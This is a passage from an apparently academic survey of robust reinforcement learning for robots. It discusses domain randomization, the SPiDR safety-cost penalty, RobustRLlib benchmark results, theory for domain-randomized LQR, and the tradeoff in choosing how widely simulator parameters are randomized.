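Some tasks have a safety limit, such as a maximum number of collisions. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) expresses this limit as a budget for a cost that accumulates alongside the reward. Domain randomization averages both the return and the cost over the source domains. The paper gives an example in which the resulting policy breaks the limit even though every simulator is very close to reality.

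The robot chooses once between two actions. Either action leads to one of two final states. The "busy" state gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step forever, and the "idle" state gives neither. With γ = 0.99, the busy state's discounted reward and discounted cost are both 99. The cost budget is 50.49.

| | Chance of "busy" in every simulator | Simulated cost | Chance of "busy" in reality | Real cost |
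|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.51 | 50.49 | 0.52 | 51.48 |
| Action 2 | 0.50 | 49.50 | 0.51 | 50.49 |

Domain randomization picks action 1, which earns more and just meets the budget in simulation but exceeds it in reality. This happens however small the simulation error is, but the excess shrinks with the error and is only 2% here. The example is therefore a better argument for leaving some of the budget unused in simulation than for the claim that small errors do great harm. Selecting the worst tenth of the simulated domains would not help, because they are all identical.

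As and colleagues start their remedy from a bound. The real cost is at most the average simulated cost plus a term that grows with the distance between simulated and real dynamics. This resembles the distance bound of Lei and colleagues, but it averages the distance over the states that the policy visits instead of taking the worst state. Nobody can measure the distance without data from the target, so they use the disagreement among simulators in its place. At every step the program runs the same state and action through n randomly drawn simulators and adds up the variances of the predicted next states. Training then uses the cost

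$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\sum_j \mathrm{Var}\big(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\big),$$

where s′ᵢ,ⱼ is component j of simulator i's prediction and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The budget stays the same. The policy can still enter states where the simulators disagree, but it has to save cost elsewhere.

The penalty reflects only differences between the simulators' predictions. For the cart with a possible mass of 3, 6 or 9, the three simulators predict accelerations of 6, 3 and 2 at a force of 18 newtons, with a variance of 2.9. At 36 newtons the predictions double and the variance rises to 11.6, so the penalty pushes the policy towards gentler forces. All three simulators omit drag, so the missing drag does not increase the penalty.

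In the two-action example, the simulators are identical and the variance comes only from chance. The variance is about 0.25 for either action, so the penalty works as a plain safety margin. At λ = 3, the best policy still takes action 1 about a quarter of the time and exceeds the real limit by 0.24. At λ = 3.96, the only policy within the budget is the correct one, which always takes action 2. Above 3.96, no policy meets the budget. Real tasks should leave more room in choosing λ, since the example sets the budget at exactly the real cost of its only safe action.

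As and colleagues prove that the policy is safe in reality if the penalty is at least as large as the harm that the modelling error can cause. Whether a penalty based on the simulators' disagreement is large enough depends on further assumptions. The real dynamics have to be close to the average of the simulators, by a measure that becomes infinite if a real next state has zero probability in every simulator. The simulated next states also need a minimum spread everywhere. Deterministic simulators that all omit the same mechanism can violate both assumptions. Even when the assumptions hold, the bound contains a term for error that the disagreement does not measure.

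SPiDR has passed two hardware tests. A fast remote-controlled car had to reach a goal among obstacles, and a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, had to follow velocity commands. The Go1's cost counted the steps in which any joint entered the outer quarter of its range, where the legs can hit each other. On both machines, domain randomization met the cost limit in simulation but went far over it in reality, while SPiDR stayed within it. The Go1 walked about equally well with either method. The car earned more reward with SPiDR because the domain randomization policy drove faster and often overshot the goal.

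A simpler precaution is to train with a smaller budget than the real one. As and colleagues tried this on the car, but even a training budget of zero did not keep the real cost within the limit. Their training algorithm could not find a policy that met such a strict budget.

In a simulated version of the car task, training used a simple model of the car and the test added tyre forces and detailed motor dynamics. SPiDR was the only one of four methods to meet the limit. No training simulator contained tyre forces, so the penalty could not have measured their effect. It may have worked because the simulators' predictions differ most when the car is driven hard, which is also when tyre forces matter most. If so, this was luck, and a designer could not count on it for other missing mechanisms.

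The main reservation about the hardware results is the choice of λ. As and colleagues advise starting with a large value and reducing it on the real machine until the measured cost approaches the budget. The first run may well be safe, but nobody knows in advance what counts as large. They ran the car with four positive values from 45 to 65 and found 45 to be a good choice. The domain randomization baseline had no setting adjusted this way on the real machine. The tests therefore show that a suitable penalty exists for these two robots, but are weaker evidence that a designer would find it without real trials.

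### Changes of a kind that training did not include

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent test of robust training in *RobustRLlib*. They put 17 robust algorithms into one software library and tested them in simulation under 273 perturbation settings. These algorithms include domain randomization and RARL but not EPOpt, which the paper only cites.

Their largest comparison tests 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms on 220 settings. Each setting changes one property of a task, such as gravity, body shape, motor strength or friction, by one of four amounts. For the hopper, the half-cheetah and a two-legged walker, the amounts are 10, 20, 30 and 40%, up or down. Most scores run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for a very good one. On average, the robust algorithms led by 10.3 points at the smallest changes and 5.1 at the largest, where both groups scored markedly lower.

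Part of this decline reflects how the algorithms were trained. On the three walking robots, domain randomization varied gravity, body shape and motor strength by only 10% in training, so three of the four test levels lay outside its range. Nobody trained a version with 40% variation for comparison. The robust methods' lead also depends on which standard algorithms they are compared with. Domain randomization and RARL together scored 9.6 points above the average standard algorithm, but only 6.6 points above the specific algorithms they modify.

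Another set of hopper tests applied different kinds of change one at a time. Among the methods that train in a simulator, domain randomization coped best with changed dynamics and with delay, although its training had not included delay. ATLA-SA, which trains against an adversary that corrupts the observations, did best with noisy observations or actions. Robustness can carry over to another kind of error, as it did when EPOpt's hopper policy was tested on torso masses absent from its training. But Chen and colleagues found that the kind of change a method was designed for does not reliably predict where it will do best.

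The results were much worse when several changes were combined. Chen and colleagues tested the strongest method of each type, ATLA-SA and RORL, the latter of which learns from a fixed set of recordings. On the hopper, a delay of 8 to 16 milliseconds lowered their scores by about two-thirds, and changed dynamics alone lowered them by even more. With all the changes combined, both methods scored less than half of what they did on the unchanged task. On the hopper they must have scored less than about a third, since the combination was worse than any single change.

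The hopper's physical changes were not extreme. Its masses varied by less than 20% and its motor strength by about 15%, although friction could fall to 38% of normal and the torso received regular pushes. The second task, in which a simulated arm pushes an object, is less informative about ordinary modelling errors because the masses of the arm's links ranged from 0.03 to 32 times their normal values.

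Neither algorithm had trained with delays, so the hopper result is evidence that robustness to one kind of change can't replace training on another. It doesn't show that randomizing delay fails. Delay is easy to add to a simulator, and Cha and colleagues included it for all their humanoid policies. Some controllers also tolerate short delays. The Laikago policies that trained without randomization still trotted on the real robot with a delay of up to 16 milliseconds.

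Chen and colleagues also tested larger simulated robots. On a Unitree G1 humanoid, the two highest-scoring policies stayed upright in only about a quarter of episodes when their commands arrived 20 to 80 milliseconds late. In a drawer-opening task, domain randomization and SPiDR both succeeded almost every time, but SPiDR stayed within the joint-cost limit in 84% of episodes and domain randomization in none. The domain randomization policy had trained without any limit, however, which makes the comparison less telling. *RobustRLlib* and *SPiDR* also share an author.

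Physical parameters may not be the main concern for a robot that relies on cameras. Chen and colleagues trained a large vision-based model to insert a battery into a computer mouse. The model kept 95% of its performance under the largest change in gravity but only 33% under the strongest image blur. An ensemble that varied only masses and friction would not reveal this weakness.

### What the theory covers

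Proofs about domain randomization exist for systems that are much simpler than a hopper. Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026), in *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis*, study linear systems of the form

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t,\qquad u_t=-Kx_t .$$

Here x is the state, u the action and w random noise. The source distribution covers the matrices A and B, and a single matrix K must serve as the policy for every system. The cost is quadratic, so it penalizes large deviations and large actions disproportionately. Gradient descent provably finds the K with the lowest average cost if it draws new systems at every step and averages over enough of them. The error shrinks by a constant factor per step until it reaches a chosen tolerance.

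EPOpt and domain randomization draw new domains for each update. In Nguyen-Le and Matni's experiments, this gave better and more consistent controllers than reusing a fixed set of systems with the same amount of computation. Fujinami and co-workers had earlier proved that gradient descent on a fixed sample reaches a nearly optimal controller.

These results establish that the program finds the best policy for the source distribution, but that policy can still fail on a target outside the distribution. Inside it, a K with a finite average cost must stabilise practically every system, because an unstable linear system has infinite cost. Averaging gives no such guarantee in the problem that EPOpt was designed for. A hopper that falls loses only the rest of the episode's reward, so a policy with a high average return can still fall in a third of the tests.

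Real robots also violate the theorem's assumptions. A leg is not a linear system, because the forces on it change abruptly when the foot lands. The theorem assumes that the policy observes the full state, but robots usually have to estimate part of it, such as the body's velocity. Training must also start from a K that already stabilises every system in the range. For the hopper, this would require a gait that already works on all the hoppers, which is most of what training is supposed to achieve.

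The most restrictive assumption concerns the width of the source distribution. Its diameter, the largest distance between any two systems in it, must satisfy

$$\mathrm{diam}(\Theta)\;\le\;\inf_{\theta}\frac{1}{50{,}000\,\max(\lVert\bar\theta\rVert,1)\,J^{*}(\theta)^{6}},$$

where J\*(θ) is the lowest achievable cost for system θ and ‖θ̄‖ is the size of the largest system in the range. Under the paper's other assumptions, J\* is at least the number of state variables. With one state variable, the entries of A and B can therefore differ by at most 0.00002, and with four by less than 0.000000005. The hopper's torso mass varied from 3 to 9. Constants like these usually reflect the method of proof, and gradient descent probably works over far wider ranges, but the theorem does not cover them.

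Any guarantee about the target domain needs an assumption about how the target relates to the source domains. The guarantee from As and colleagues assumes that reality is close to the average of their simulators. Lei and colleagues assume nothing that specific, but their bound is too loose to certify a policy for a hopper.

### Too wide and too narrow

A small linear example shows what the designer trades when choosing a range. A controller tries to keep an error x at zero. At each step it sends the command −kx, a motor of uncertain strength b carries it out, and noise with variance 1 disturbs the result:

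$$x_{t+1}=(1-bk)\,x_t+w_t,\qquad \text{long-run variance}=\frac{1}{1-(1-bk)^2}.$$

The nominal motor has strength b = 1. The error grows without limit if bk reaches 2. For each range of motor strengths, the table gives the k with the lowest worst-case variance.

| Range of b in training | Best k | Variance at b = 1 | Worst variance in the range | Unstable from b = |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
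| 0.5 to 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 to 3 | 0.57 | 1.23 | 2.04 | 3.5 |
| 0.2 to 5 | 0.38 | 1.61 | 6.76 | 5.2 |

A controller that might have to drive a motor five times as strong as expected must correct gently, so it corrects the nominal motor's errors slowly. With the widest range, the variance on the nominal motor is 61% higher than it needs to be. Either of the two narrow ranges avoids this extra variance, but the system becomes unstable with a motor of strength 2.

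Policies can fail when the training domains vary too much or too little. The drawer-opening policy of Chebotar and colleagues became too cautious to finish the task when the cabinet's position varied widely in training. Iannotta and colleagues cite an earlier study of robots that handle cloth and other soft objects, in which randomizing the camera's position helped transfer but too much randomization harmed it. With policies trained on a single mass, the hopper fell at masses close to that one.

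Widening a parameter's range helps only if the target differs from the simulator in that parameter. When As and colleagues widened a simulated car's throttle range in steps from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, policies trained with domain randomization broke the safety limit at every width. The test car differed in its tyre forces and motor dynamics, which no throttle setting reproduces.

Testing the finished policies on new simulations can reveal a policy that has failed to learn or has adapted too closely to the domains it saw, but it can't show which training range is right. In the table, the narrow range gives a gain of 1.00 and the wide range gives 0.57. On new motors drawn evenly from 0.5 to 1.5, the average variance is 1.10 with the first gain and 1.32 with the second, so the narrow range does better. On motors drawn from 0.5 to 3, the first gain is unstable for 40% of them, so the wide range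 does better. Each controller does better on the test that matches its own training, and choosing the test requires the same guess about the real motor as choosing the training range.

Automatic domain randomization has the same problem, because its final range depends on what the policy can handle. Testing in a different physics engine is somewhat more independent, since the designer did not choose that engine's errors, but the real robot may differ from both engines in the same way.

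The choice of range matters more for EPOpt than for plain domain randomization, because a small ε concentrates training on extreme domains. In the table, the worst variance also always occurs at the two ends of the range, and the designer often knows least about those values. Raising the upper limit on torso mass from 9 to 12 to be safe may hardly change the average return over the distribution, but the worst tenth could then consist largely of hoppers that do not exist.

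Only information about the target can settle the question. In the example, measuring the target's responses to a few known commands would pin down b well enough to rule out most of the widest range. This is harder for a robot with dozens of uncertain parameters, some of which may be impossible to estimate separately. Even so, roughly measuring the few that most affect the task is likely to be more useful than another round of simulated tests.
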